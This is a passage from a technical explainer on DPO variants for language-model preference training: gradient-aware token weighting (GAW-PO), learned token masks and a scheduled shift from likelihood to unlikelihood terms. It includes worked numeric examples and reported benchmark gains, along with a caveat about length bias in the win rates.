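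Normalising doesn't remove the overlap, so as c approaches 1, both changes shrink towards zero and the policy learns very little from the pair. The method also needs a separate gradient for each response in each pair, which slows training. When the policy has already learned a response, that response's gradient is tiny, so normalising gives it a large coefficient. The guarantee holds for one pair under plain gradient descent, so other pairs or Adam's rescaling can undo it.

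Token masking reduces the overlap itself by leaving out shared words, some of which had nearly parallel gradients in the GPT-2 experiment. Yuan and colleagues propose a loss that multiplies each token's log-ratio by a mask of 0 or 1, so each token's coefficient is the pair weight times its mask. The model learns the masks during training, with a penalty on the number of tokens kept that makes it drop most tokens. Learned masks may keep the tokens that widen the gap most easily instead of those that made the response worse. Yuan and colleagues tested neither proposal.

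*GAW-PO* gives each rejected token a weight between these extremes. Before training, it computes the gradient g_t of every rejected token's log-probability and takes its inner product with two directions, the gradient of the paired chosen response and the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's score a_t. A high score means that pushing the token down would also push down text the policy should learn. The weight is

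ω_t = σ(−a_t / max|a|),

where the maximum runs over the tokens of that response. During DPO, each rejected token's coefficient is the shared weight βσ(−s) times ω_t, and the chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

Suppose a rejected response has three tokens whose inner products with the chosen gradient are 4, 2 and −1, which add up to 5. Leaving out the dataset average, their weights are 0.27, 0.38 and 0.56, which reduce the sum to 1.3. Giving every token the average of these weights, 0.40, would reduce it only to 2.0. If the chosen gradient's squared norm is 4, the chosen response becomes more likely in both cases, but more so with separate weights.

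In *GAW-PO*, the scaled score lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The paper describes a wider range, from 0 to 1, with conflicting tokens close to the full DPO penalty. The method roughly halves the push on the rejected response and then adjusts it token by token. This explains why a uniform weight of 0.489, which is *DPO-Shift* with a constant f, recovered much of the gain in stability in the experiment described earlier.

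Olmo 3 7B, trained on about 209,000 pairs, scored an average of 0.97 points higher with *GAW-PO* than with DPO, and 0.65 points higher than with the best competing method, across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. With smaller values of β, DPO became sharply worse while *GAW-PO* kept improving, so the benefit may be larger in runs that move far from the reference. To reduce computation, *GAW-PO* calculates gradients only for a small set of added parameters. It also calculates the weights once, from the starting model, so they may become less accurate as the policy changes.

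### When the balance should change during training

All these remedies apply one rule throughout training. Wang and colleagues instead shift the emphasis from the likelihood term to the unlikelihood term, because their gradient measurements suggested that the two exchange roles. If w is DPO's pair weight at the current step, the coefficients are

chosen: 2(1 − λ)w
rejected: 2λw.

λ is 0 until step t₁, rises in a straight line and stays at 1 from step t₂. Training begins as weighted SFT on the chosen responses, matches DPO when λ is 0.5, and ends by only pushing rejected responses down. Wang and colleagues call the method controlled DPO, or cDPO. Label-smoothed DPO has the same abbreviation, there short for conservative DPO, so a setting named "cdpo" in someone's code could mean either loss.

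The ratio of the coefficients is (1 − λ)/λ. For the pair in the first table, it lies in the separating range only while λ is between 0.36 and 0.44. Before that, both responses become more likely, and afterwards both become less likely, so the method doesn't reliably move the two likelihoods in opposite directions. It is meant to help because imitating the preferred response first and suppressing the rejected one later may work better than doing both at once.

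The best schedule varied widely between models, partly because the runs used different batch sizes. The transition ran from step 2,500 to 6,500 for Pythia 2.8B, from step 100 to 200 for Qwen3 1.7B, and from step 20 to 60 for Llama 3 8B.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the method with the same AlpacaEval comparison they used in their removal experiments and averaged the results over three training runs. The table shows the selected schedule's win rate against the SFT model and the range of win rates for the other schedules they tried.

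| Model | DPO | Scheduled DPO, alternative schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.1% | 83.6% to 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 69.5% to 77.5% |

These are the largest gains reported for any of the remedies, and they don't depend on one particular schedule. But they too come from the method's developers, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. A policy that starts with imitation and ends with suppression may write longer answers than one trained with DPO, and judges often prefer longer answers. Comparing the answers' average lengths, or repeating the evaluation with a length correction, would show how much of the gain remains.
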